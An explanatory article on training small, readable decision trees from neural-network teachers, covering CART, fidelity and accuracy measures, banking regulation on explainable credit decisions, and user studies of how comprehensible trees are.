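# Training Readable Decision Trees from Neural Networks: What Accuracy Is Lost and Recovered

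## Decision trees, neural networks and how one can teach the other

A decision tree is a predictive model built from yes/no questions. A lender's tree might test whether an applicant has high debt, then whether they have paid late before, and end with the prediction "will default" or "will repay". A person can check the prediction by hand. A neural network makes the same kind of prediction by multiplying and adding many thousands of numbers. It often predicts better than a small tree, but nobody can follow its calculations by eye.

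Many organisations therefore use the tree and accept the lost accuracy. They can instead try to recover some of it by training the network first, using its outputs to help train a small tree, and then using the tree alone. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (Biehler, Guermazi and Starck, 2022) tests this method at the French banking group BPCE, on card fraud and on losses from defaulted accounts. How much accuracy the method recovers depends on the data, the size of the tree and what information passes from the network to the tree.

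### Tables and classifiers

The data are tabular, arranged in rows and named columns as in a spreadsheet. Each row is a case, such as a person or a loan. Most columns are features, the facts available before the prediction, and one column is the label, the outcome to predict. Adult, a public data set that Biehler and colleagues used, has 48,842 rows, one per employee. Its 14 features include age, education and working hours, and its label records whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year.

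A classifier is a model that puts each row into one of a fixed set of classes. A regression model predicts a number, such as the share of a defaulted loan that the bank will lose. Training means adjusting the model until its predictions fit rows with known labels. Testing uses other rows, because a model can overfit, which means it fits its training rows very well but does badly on new ones.

### How CART grows a tree

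Every decision tree starts with a single question. Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, an end point that holds a prediction. The depth of the tree is the largest number of questions on any path. *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees* (Loh, 2014) gives a tree for a small, classic data set of 150 iris flowers of three types. If the petal is shorter than 2.45 cm, the tree predicts Setosa. Otherwise, it predicts Versicolour if the petal is narrower than 1.75 cm and Virginica if not. The tree has three leaves and a depth of two, uses only two of the four measurements, and classifies 144 of the 150 flowers correctly.

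Trees can grow quickly because each extra level can double the number of leaves. A tree of yes/no questions always has one more leaf than it has questions. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses trees to imitate the neural controllers of cooperating agents, and a tree of depth 15 in that paper has about 1,800 questions.

The standard algorithm for growing trees is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published in 1984. It starts with all the training rows in one group and searches for the question that best separates the classes. A numerical column with n distinct values can be cut in n − 1 places, and CART tries every cut in every column. The best question divides the rows into two groups, and CART repeats the search inside each group. The procedure is greedy, so it never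 goes back to change an earlier question.

For classification, CART normally uses Gini impurity to choose the best question. A group's impurity is 1 − Σp², where p is a class's share of the group and the sum runs over all the classes. A group with a single class scores 0, and one divided evenly between two classes scores 0.5, the maximum for two classes. To score a question, CART averages the impurity of the two resulting groups, weighted by number of rows. The *Decision Trees* user guide for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, gives the full formula.

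Eight loan applicants are enough to show the arithmetic (1 means yes):

| Applicant | High debt (D) | Late payments (L) | Default (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the eight applicants defaulted, so the impurity before any question is 1 − (3/8)² − (5/8)², or about 0.469. A question about debt puts applicants 1 to 4 together, three defaults and one repayment, with impurity 1 − (3/4)² − (1/4)² = 0.375. Applicants 5 to 8 all repaid, so their impurity is 0. Each group holds half the rows, so the average is 0.1875. A question about late payments puts two defaults among the four applicants with late payments (impurity 0.5) and one among the other four (0.375). The average is 0.4375, barely below the initial 0.469, so CART splits on debt.

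The tree could stop there, with two leaves. Each leaf predicts its majority class and gives a probability, which is the share of its training rows in that class. The chance of default is 0.75 with high debt and 0 without. The tree classifies seven of the eight applicants correctly and gets applicant 4 wrong. A second question, about late payments, splits the four applicants with high debt, putting applicants 1 and 2 in one leaf and applicants 3 and 4 in another. This lowers the average impurity to 0.125. Applicants 3 and 4 have the same features but different outcomes, so no tree using these two columns can classify both correctly, and the larger tree still gets seven of the eight right.

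Pruning removes questions like that one. Tree algorithms before CART stopped growing a tree when another question would improve it too little. CART, as Loh recounts, deliberately grows too large a tree and then prunes it to minimise R + α × (number of leaves), where R is the tree's error on the training rows and α is a penalty per leaf. If R counts wrong answers, the second question above does not reduce R, so any positive α removes it. scikit-learn measures R by impurity instead, so the question stays until α reaches 0.1875 − 0.125 = 0.0625.

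CART uses cross-validation to choose how far to prune a tree, with ten parts by default according to the overview *Classification and regression trees* (2011). It holds out a tenth of the rows, grows and prunes a tree on the rest, tests it on the held-out tenth, and repeats this for each of the other nine tenths. Someone who wants a readable tree can also cap its depth in advance.

With two classes, Gini impurity equals 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of the labels when they are coded as 0 and 1. When the target is a number, CART normally picks the question that leaves the least variance within the groups, so Gini impurity and variance choose the same questions on 0/1 labels. Variance works just as well on targets like 0.8 or 0.3, so a network's probabilities can replace the labels.

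### What a neural network computes

A neural network passes the features through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The last layer produces one raw score zᵢ, called a logit, for each class i. A logit can be any number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so class i gets probability qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). If an applicant's logits are 2 for default and 0 for repayment, the probability of default is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. Logits of 5 and 3 would give the same probability, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

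No single weight in a neural network corresponds to a rule. Biehler and colleagues trained a modest network on Connect-4, a public data set of positions from the board game with the result of each game. Its hidden layers have 256, 128 and 128 units, with 49,152 weights between those three layers alone. The effect of each weight depends on the units before and after it, and a unit that outputs zero for one row of data may decide the result for the next. Researchers tried to translate networks unit by unit, treating each unit as an on/off switch and writing down the conditions that turn it on. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, reported that this kind of method typically gave rule sets far too complex for anyone to understand. They instead ignored the weights and used only the network's outputs.

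### Teacher, student tree and plain tree

Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The teacher is the accurate but hard-to-read model that supplies the outputs. It is usually a neural network, although Biehler and colleagues point out that any classifier that gives probabilities could be used. The student tree is the decision tree trained using the teacher's outputs. It should be compared with a plain tree, which has the same maximum depth but is trained only on the original labels.

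Comparing student and plain trees at equal depth matters because a plain tree can gain accuracy by growing deeper, which makes it harder to read. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (Liu, Wang and Matwin, 2018) compared the two on Connect-4. The student tree was 3 percentage points more accurate at depth 10, but only 1.5 points more accurate with no depth limit. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to the plain tree growing much deeper than the student, though the teacher was also somewhat weaker in the unlimited comparison, which may account for part of the difference.

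Once trained, the student tree works without the teacher. A surrogate is a simple model that people fit to a network to explain it while the network stays in use. The same tree could serve either purpose, but a deployed tree needs to be right about the applicants, while a surrogate needs to match the network, including where the network is wrong.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy is the share of test cases that a model gets right. Fidelity is the share on which the tree gives the same answer as the network it was trained to imitate, right or wrong. Craven and Shavlik reported both for trees they had extracted from networks. One of their four tasks was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. The network was 90.6% accurate and the tree 87.6%. Fidelity was 85.7%, so the tree was right slightly more often than it agreed with the network.

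A student that sometimes disagrees with its teacher can be either more or less accurate than the teacher. Suppose a teacher is right on 90 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and a student gives the same answer as the teacher on 85. On each of the 15 disagreements, exactly one of the two is right. At best, the disagreements include all ten of the teacher's mistakes, so the student corrects those ten, gets the other five wrong, and is right on 95 cases. At worst, the teacher is right on all 15 disagreements and the student repeats the teacher's ten mistakes, so the student is right on 75.

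With two classes, teacher accuracy a and fidelity f, the student's accuracy lies between a + f − 1 and 1 − |a − f|, provided that a + f is at least 1. For a = 0.90 and f = 0.85, the range is 0.75 to 0.95, so the student can be more accurate than its teacher. This is impossible with perfect fidelity (f = 1), because the student repeats every mistake the teacher makes and both limits equal a.

For the promoter task, the limits on the tree's accuracy are 0.763 and 0.951, so fidelity alone would have been a poor guide to how good the tree was. The two models disagreed on 14.3% of cases, and the tree was only 3 points less accurate than the network, so it must have been right in about two out of five disagreements. All of the disagreements count as failures if the tree is meant to explain the network, but a laboratory that planned to use the tree itself would benefit from the ones it got right.

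Both measures must be computed on cases not used in training. For instance, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* trains its trees on 100,000 examples of the network's behaviour and computes fidelity on another 20,000.

### Measuring the gain

The recovered share is the student tree's accuracy gain over the plain tree, divided by the teacher's lead over the plain tree. It is 0 if teaching left accuracy unchanged, 1 if the student matched the teacher, and negative if the student did worse than the plain tree. On Connect-4 at depth 12, Biehler and colleagues got 71.4% accuracy from the plain tree, 74.66% from their best student tree and 81.5% from the network. The student therefore recovered 3.26 of 10.1 points, or 32%. This share is approximate because the plain tree's accuracy had a standard deviation of one point over ten random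 splits of the data. Such noise distorts the share more when the teacher's lead is smaller.

Earlier studies of networks that teach other networks report similar figures. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained one speech-recognition network on the combined outputs of ten, and it kept more than 80% of the ten's combined improvement in accuracy. They compared this with others' earlier attempt, which closed 28% of the gap in error between a small network and a large one. A small tree has much less capacity to copy a network than another network does, so 80% is not a fair target for it.

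Some papers instead report retention, which is the student's score as a share of the teacher's. *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026) reports that students built with LightGBM, which combines many trees, retain 98.8 to 99.6% of the teacher's score. Retention tends to overstate how much the student gained from the teacher. In the Connect-4 example, the student tree retains 92% of the network's accuracy, but the plain tree, trained without the network's help, was already at 88%.

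Accuracy is not always the right score to start from either. In the card data at BPCE only 0.07% of transactions were fraudulent, so a model that waved everything through would be 99.93% accurate and catch no fraud. Three other measures are common:

- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that the model catches).
- AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guesswork.
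- Mean squared error is the average squared difference between predicted and actual values, and lower is better.

The one-question loan tree, scored on its own eight applicants, has an accuracy of 0.875, an F1 of 0.86 and an AUC of 0.90. The mean squared error of its probabilities is 0.094.

### Where the idea came from

Morgan and Sonquist published the first regression tree algorithm in 1963, two decades before CART. In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik extracted trees from neural networks with an algorithm called TREPAN, and Breiman and Shang grew single "born-again" trees from ensembles, models that combine many trees. In both cases the teacher labelled new, artificial examples for the student. In 2006 Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil used a similar method, which they called model compression, to train a single neural network from an ensemble of many different kinds of model. Hinton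 and colleagues introduced the name distillation in 2015, when they trained small networks on a large model's probabilities, or soft targets. Their goal was to reduce the computation needed to serve many users, not to make models readable. Liu and colleagues returned to trees in 2018 and believed they were the first to distil deep networks into ordinary decision trees on data with more than two classes. The distillation experiments in *MotherTree* (2026) use newer teachers, TabPFN 2.6 and TabPFN-3. These are tabular foundation models, large networks trained in advance on many tables that can predict on a new table without separate training.

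## Why organisations ask for models they can read

Training a tree from a network is extra work, which is only worthwhile if someone needs the tree. A refused customer wants the reason for one decision, a validator has to check the whole model, and an engineer may need a model that an old payment system can run. Biehler and colleagues refer to a regulatory obligation for banks to use interpretable models. The main legal texts are less strict, and the practical reasons for a small model are often stronger than the legal ones.

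### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated CK as a poor risk. When CK asked how it had reached that rating, the agency replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it disclosed showed very good credit standing. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

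The CJEU decided the case under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them significantly. Exceptions include cases where a contract makes the automated decision necessary or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision whose reasons they do not understand, so they have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data.

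A company does not satisfy that right by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It must give an intelligible explanation even if the system is complex. The Austrian court could, however, find it sufficient to tell CK how much different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

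A lender can do all of this without a readable model. For example, it can rerun a neural network with a lower debt figure and truthfully report that the answer changes. A small tree makes this easier. With the one-question loan tree described earlier, the lender could tell every refused applicant that low debt would have reversed the prediction. But a lender that sent a customer a tree with 1,800 questions would probably fail the Court's test, just like one that sent a formula.

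The US rule is older and has a similar effect. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must send an adverse-action notice with either the specific main reasons or instructions for getting them. Saying that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender scored, but does not require a particular method for selecting them. A lender can therefore use a tree, a scorecard or an ensemble, as long as it reports its reasons accurately.

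The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Providers must design these systems so that the businesses using them can interpret the output and staff can oversee them, but the Act does not prescribe a type of model. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Private lenders' systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Replacing an ensemble with a student tree after that date would presumably count as such a change.

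Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that harms them. This article was not postponed, but it applies only to systems that the postponed sections classify as high-risk, so its effect before December 2027 is uncertain. A simple model may still fall under the Act, because the Act classifies risk by what a system is for. In late 2025 it was still unclear whether logistic regression, a standard statistical method much older than today's machine learning, counts as AI under the Act.

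### Audit and validation

Banks must also satisfy the internal validators, auditors and supervisors who examine the model itself. The European Banking Authority (EBA) guidelines on loan origination, published in 2020, have applied since June 2021. According to the law blog PayTechLaw's summary, the management of a bank that automates lending must understand how the bank uses the technology, and its credit-risk staff must be able to explain how it behaves. The text in Open Risk Manual's *Technology-enabled innovation for credit granting* also calls for traceable, auditable and robust models.

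One sentence there comes close to requiring a readable model. If a model's users need explanations, "consideration should be given to developing an interpretable model". A bank that considers one and rejects it for good reasons would seem to have complied.

PayTechLaw objects that banks ought to understand their traditional methods just as well, and that the guidelines assume new technology to be the riskier choice. That is fair, but the same standard is easier to meet with some models than with others. A tree of depth four has at most 16 leaves, so a validator can check how many past borrowers each one contains and whether the rule leading to it makes sense. The validator can only test a network by seeing how it behaves on chosen inputs.

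The guidelines require documentation of a model's methodology, assumptions and data inputs, according to Open Risk Manual's *Creditworthiness Assessment Model*, and a student tree's methodology includes its teacher. Biehler and colleagues concede that training a complex model and then its student is convoluted, and they expect bank managers to be able to explain how a model was trained as well as why it made a given decision. A student tree's decisions are easy to explain, but its training is harder to explain than a plain tree's.

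Scrutiny is closest for the internal ratings-based (IRB) models that banks use to calculate the capital they must hold against credit losses. The EBA's *Discussion paper on machine learning for IRB models* (2021) contrasted complex machine learning models with regression and "simple decision trees", and described the complex ones as often less transparent. Supervisors have not ruled out the complex models, though. The European Central Bank (ECB) extended its guide to internal models to machine learning in July 2025, as Management Solutions' *Guide to internal models* reports, and issued the latest version in June 2026.

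In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance asking banks for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people with no stake in the model, and for documentation that would let an outsider understand how the model works. A bank could meet both demands with a complex model, but it would take more effort.

Validation also gives some banks a teacher model for distillation. According to GARP's *The rise of machine learning in IRB models*, an article from a professional body for risk managers, banks build machine-learning "challenger" models to estimate the best performance their simpler official model could achieve. A bank with a good challenger has already trained the teacher, which is the more resource-intensive part of distillation.

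### Systems that run only simple rules

When a customer pays online by card, the bank has a split second to accept or refuse. Biehler and colleagues at BPCE give this time limit, together with old systems and the cost of replacing them, as a reason why models may have to consist of simple operations and conditions. A tree of depth six suits such a system because it needs at most six comparisons per payment, and an engineer can enter it into an old rules engine as at most 64 if-then rules. The teacher never runs on that system, so it can be large and slow.

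The need for a smaller, faster model would remain even if nobody read the tree. It is also the one need that software for explaining complex models cannot meet, because explaining a network does not make it smaller or faster.

### Experts who want to correct the model

CART puts each threshold where it best splits the training data. If that is a debt of €4,873, a credit officer may prefer €5,000, which is easier for staff to remember and will rarely change a decision. Biehler and colleagues say that experts usually simplify thresholds and restrict the variables in bank risk models. They left these edits out of their experiments to compare the methods on equal terms, so their results do not show how much of a student tree's gain would remain after an expert's changes. Experts cannot edit a network this way, because changing one weight alters its predictions for many cases at once, in ways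 that are hard to foresee.

Experts can also use a readable model to find faults in the data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records included free-text trouble tickets and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. When the data was held fixed, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again.

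*Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, an industry reply to the EBA's 2021 paper, argues that the need for a readable model is greatest when the model contradicts the expert. With a decision tree, the expert can find the question that leads to the disagreement and see which questions are missing. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, does not consider the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know the score omits it.

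### Protocols that people carry out by hand

People use some models without a computer, and others need a person to enter every input. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. With three entries it would be about 3%.

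A far shorter rule predicted new arrests about as well in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found this rule list, which is in effect a decision tree where every "yes" leads straight to an answer. A court officer could apply it from memory and see that it uses age and sex, though whether a court should jail people on that basis is a separate question.

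Medicine has used readable models for decades, usually as scoring systems, where a clinician adds up a few points for age, symptoms or test results. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that these systems are small enough to memorise. A laboratory might also want a printed tree that shows a technician which measurement to take next. Neither the clinician nor the technician could use an unreadable model this way, however well someone explained it afterwards.

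### What banks use in practice

Between May and August 2025, ECB and national supervisors held workshops with 13 of the banks that had reported using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. Ten used it for credit scoring and ten for fraud detection. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that "decision tree-based" models were the main type for both purposes, and that banks used neural networks mainly for fraud detection.

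"Decision tree-based" can cover tree ensembles, so the banks' use of such models is not evidence that they prefer trees people can read. The annex, the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), gives gradient boosting as an example of what banks use against fraud. A boosted model can add up the outputs of hundreds of trees, which makes it about as hard to follow as a network. Most of the banks also ran explainability tools on their models, which they would hardly need for a single tree of depth four.

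Most of the banks told the supervisors that they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions. Some could name the factors behind a result but could not describe the process in detail. The banks did not agree on what explainability means or on what it means to keep a human involved. In some cases the human only explained a credit decision to a customer who asked. Banks sometimes fully automated small retail loans, and Article 22 of the GDPR is most likely to apply to those decisions.

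The workshops also suggest that not all banks share BPCE's technical limits. The fraud models in the sample worked in real time and passed alerts to human investigators, so at least some banks can run more than simple rules at the moment of payment. In lending, banks tended to replace or complement existing models with AI. They often ran both for a while and saw the older model as extra assurance that they could explain the outcome.

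All this evidence is self-reported by a small group of banks. Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from it to the whole sector, and the ECB did not assess the quality of the banks' explanations.

### Rudin's objection to surrogates

If the law accepts an explanation, a bank could keep its network and fit a small tree to it as a surrogate. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions this is a mistake. The argument has four steps:

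1. An "explanation" of a black box, as researchers commonly use the word, is a second model that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour.
2. If the second model reproduced all of it, nobody would need the black box. The organisation could use the second model alone.
3. If it reproduces less than all of it, it is wrong about some cases. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time gives a wrong account of one case in ten.
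4. Even where the two agree, they may reach the same answer from different features, so the surrogate may give a false reason for a correct match.

Rudin concludes that people who make high-stakes decisions should use a readable model in the first place.

The second step is sound as long as "all" means every possible input. A fidelity of 100% on a test set would not be enough, because the two models might still differ on the next applicant. The third step is weaker. Rudin says that a person who cannot tell whether an explanation is correct cannot trust it or the black box. But a bank can run both models on each applicant, see whether they agree, and withhold the surrogate's explanation where they do not. A poor description of a model is also not evidence that the model predicts badly.

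The fourth step is more harmful because comparing outputs cannot expose the problem. Rudin's example is the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. Its journalists fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model using only those two could have produced the same pattern. Whether or not COMPAS is fair, the journalists could not tell from the fitted model which features COMPAS used. A bank that relied on such a model to write its refusal letters could give customers reasons that had nothing to do with its decision.

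Rudin noted that the GDPR required an explanation, not an interpretable model, and left unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate or faithful. The CJEU has since asked for the procedure and principles "actually applied". A surrogate that reaches the same answers by a different procedure may not meet that requirement, although no court in these cases has ruled on surrogates. The US requirement to describe the factors actually scored raises the same difficulty.

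The objection does not apply to a student tree that the bank uses in place of the network, because there is no longer a second model for the tree to misdescribe. The questions on an applicant's path are the calculation that produced the decision. The tree's disagreements with the network matter only where the tree is wrong. Rudin's argument therefore supports deploying the student tree, provided that it is accurate enough.

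A path shows how the tree reached a decision, but not why training put a threshold where it did. For a student tree, part of the reason lies in the network, whose mistakes the tree may also have copied. Rudin cites a network that read chest X-rays partly by picking up the word "portable", which described the equipment rather than the patient's health. If a tree learned a similar shortcut from a table, the shortcut would appear as a question in the tree, but a doctor could notice it only if the column's name made it clear.

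### Ensembles with explanation tools

Many people in finance think a readable model is unnecessary. In *Machine learning for credit*, Borovkova (2021) calls the black-box criticism "quite outdated" and the easiest to refute, because several tools now interpret complex models. In its reply to the EBA, the industry likewise says that banks can describe the results of complex models much as they describe those of traditional ones.

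The strength of this case depends on the tool. LIME fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one applicant. That model is a small surrogate, so Rudin's third and fourth steps apply to it directly. SHAP gives each feature a share of the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction, and the shares add up to the whole difference. This accounts for the actual output, but an applicant who learns that debt contributed 12 points to a risk score still does not know how much less debt would have been enough for approval.

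A counterfactual explanation supplies that figure, for instance that the applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. The lender can check it by running the real model on the changed data, so it need not be an approximation. Such an explanation is also close to what the CJEU suggested might suffice for CK. Rudin objects that several different changes would usually have led to approval, and the lender does not know which is easiest for a given person. One applicant could pay off debt, while another would find it easier to get a better-paid job. Trees have the same difficulty, but with a small tree the lender can list every path that ends in approval and let the applicant choose.

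An ensemble with well-chosen tools can serve a single refused applicant nearly as well as a tree. It helps much less when a validator wants to check every rule or an expert wants to move a threshold, and it doesn't help a clinician without a computer. Some tasks don't need a readable model. Rudin and colleagues themselves consider interpretability probably unnecessary for advertising, or where a person can easily check the result, as when software outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan.

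### What a less accurate model costs

A readable model may also harm the people it benefits if it is less accurate. In BPCE's fraud work, every false alarm can mean an unwarranted call to a customer, and every missed fraud leaves either the bank or the customer with a loss. At BPCE's fraud rate of 0.07%, 700 of every million card payments are fraudulent. Suppose an ensemble and a readable tree each catch 500 of them, but 25% of the ensemble's alarms are correct and only 20% of the tree's. The ensemble then raises 1,500 false alarms and the tree 2,000, so choosing the tree could mean 500 more unwarranted calls to customers.

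A lender that uses a simpler, less accurate model refuses some people whom a better model would have accepted. Banks at the ECB workshops said that AI let them lend more with fewer defaults, although they had trouble putting a figure on the financial benefit. In medicine, the simpler model misses illness in some patients. A patient whom it wrongly clears has no cause to question the result, whereas a refused borrower can ask for the reason and dispute it.

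Rudin denies that readable models are generally less accurate on tabular data, so in some applications using one may lose almost no accuracy. Rudin also proposes two rules that would make organisations check. The stricter rule would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. No EU or US rule described here goes that far. The milder rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. An organisation that tested only a plain tree could still overstate how much accuracy a readable model loses, because a student tree of the same depth might have done better.

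## What makes a decision tree readable

Refused borrowers, validators, credit officers and clinicians all want a model they can read, but they do different things with it. Those tasks are a better guide to readability than the look of the tree. A tree is readable to the extent that a person can do the following without a computer:

- follow one case from the top question to a leaf and get the tree's answer
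- state the whole rule, so that it covers every case
- spot a mistake, such as a question that makes no sense for the people it applies to
- predict the effect of a change, such as how much less debt would turn a refusal into an approval.

*Literati* (2026), a paper on a newer kind of tree, uses "simulability" to mean the ability to trace and reproduce a decision by hand. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) separate explanations that justify a particular decision from those that teach someone how the model behaves. They treat the question of how far a feature must move to change the decision as teaching, even though a borrower who is refused a loan asks it about a single case. This makes sense for a tree, because the borrower's path gives the reason for the refusal, but finding the nearest approval may require looking at a quite different branch.

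### One path and the whole tree

To follow one case through a decision tree, a reader answers at most as many questions as the tree is deep. Describing the whole tree means reading every leaf, and a tree of depth d can have up to 2^d leaves. At depth 10, one case takes at most ten questions, while the whole tree can have 1,024 leaves. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between local complexity, which cannot exceed the depth, and global complexity, which counts each leaf as one rule.

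A tree can also be harder to put into words than its depth suggests. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) compares trees with rules that fit into one sentence. Any sentence with two clauses can be written as a tree of depth two, but a tree of depth two can contain three different clauses, because each branch can test a different second clause. By the same reasoning, a tree of depth four can contain 15 different clauses.

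Besides depth and number of leaves, researchers often report average path length. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (Schaaf, Huber and Maucher, 2019) defines this as the average number of questions a case goes through before it gets a prediction. These measures can rank trees differently. For example, two trees might each have 15 questions and 16 leaves. One is balanced, with a depth of 4, and every case goes through four questions. The other is a chain with a depth of 15, where every "yes" leads to a prediction and every "no" except the last leads to another question. If equal numbers of cases reach each leaf, the chain's average path is 8.4 questions. If each question instead settles half of the remaining cases, the average is only about 2, and most people will find the chain quicker to use than the balanced tree.

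The number of features in a tree shows how many facts someone has to collect, but not how often the tree uses each one. Upadhya and Cohen (2025) point out in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* that several questions about the same feature on one path make it hard to see how that feature affects the answer. In their made-up example with two features, an ordinary tree needs six questions and a depth of four to separate the classes.

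### Experiments with students and data miners

Trees are not always the easiest format to read. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) tested business students who had never used any of these formats. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They did best with decision tables in which exactly one entry matches each case. A bank could print a small tree as such a table, with one row per leaf, so the result may reflect the layout more than the choice of model.

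In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) studied only trees and varied their shape. They asked 69 people, both data-mining experts and novices, 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. They recorded how long people took, whether they were right and how hard they found each question. The depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer a question, which ranged from 1 to 7, mattered most. The same tree could therefore be easy for one question and hard for another. This is the best evidence for considering path length separately from tree size.

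Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) tested a larger tree in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. They trained a random forest to predict diabetes risk and extracted from it a tree with 31 nodes (15 questions and 16 leaves). They compared the tree with a rule list, which the reader must take in order. Forty-six graduate students with a background in machine learning answered five questions about each model, such as which patients a smoking cessation programme should target, and skipped any they could not work out in a minute or two.

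The students did better with the tree (p = 0.02), although it was much larger than the list. On a question that required them to see that only the list's first three lines mattered for patients on arthritis medication, 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on the matching question about the tree. A rule halfway down a list applies only if every earlier rule has failed, so the reader has to keep all the earlier rules in mind. The researchers had to adapt the questions to each model, so the percentages are not exactly comparable.

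In the other half of the study, the model had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The students compared a 15-node tree with a decision set, a collection of separate if-then rules. The difference in their accuracy was not significant.

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, used the same balancing problem to compare a tree and a decision list with a neural network, which they simplified to make the arithmetic easier. In an online questionnaire, 15 people worked out by hand what each model would do in five situations. They finished faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as more usable and interpretable (p < 0.0001 in each case). When the researchers later showed them the full network, participants consistently said they would have given up on it. The published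 results do not include how often participants answered correctly.

### Experiments with the public

Designers often treat decision trees as suitable for anyone. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) includes them among twelve forms of explanation chosen because people should need no technical knowledge to understand them. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) gives reason for caution. The researchers recruited 50 crowd workers and analysed the answers of 49, about four-fifths of them aged 30 or under. Each person read heart disease predictions for several invented patients, with an explanation from a small tree written out in sentences. Some explanations gave only the patient's own path through the tree, while others listed every rule that led to "high risk". Participants then marked which of the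 patient's features the model had used.

| Explanation | Leaves in the tree | Error in marking features (0 to 1) | Participants' rating of their understanding (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path, easier | 6 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| One path, harder | 9 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Whole tree, easier | 6 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Whole tree, harder | 10 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

People's error was more than four times as large with the harder whole tree as with the easier path, but they rated their understanding of both about equally, with no significant differences. This weakens any evidence that relies on such ratings, including part of Silva and colleagues' evidence.

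Participants made errors partly because a whole tree contains more features than a path. The harder explanations also included facts that counted against the conclusion, introduced by "even if", as in "high risk even if not a heavy smoker". About half or more of the participants left out the feature that followed those words. A diagram might have helped, but a letter refusing someone a loan would probably use sentences too.

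In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) asked 50 participants to use a tree to predict the moves of a program that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Each participant answered four questions and then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The paper charts the answers, times and ratings, but it gives no overall accuracy figure and includes no other model for comparison.

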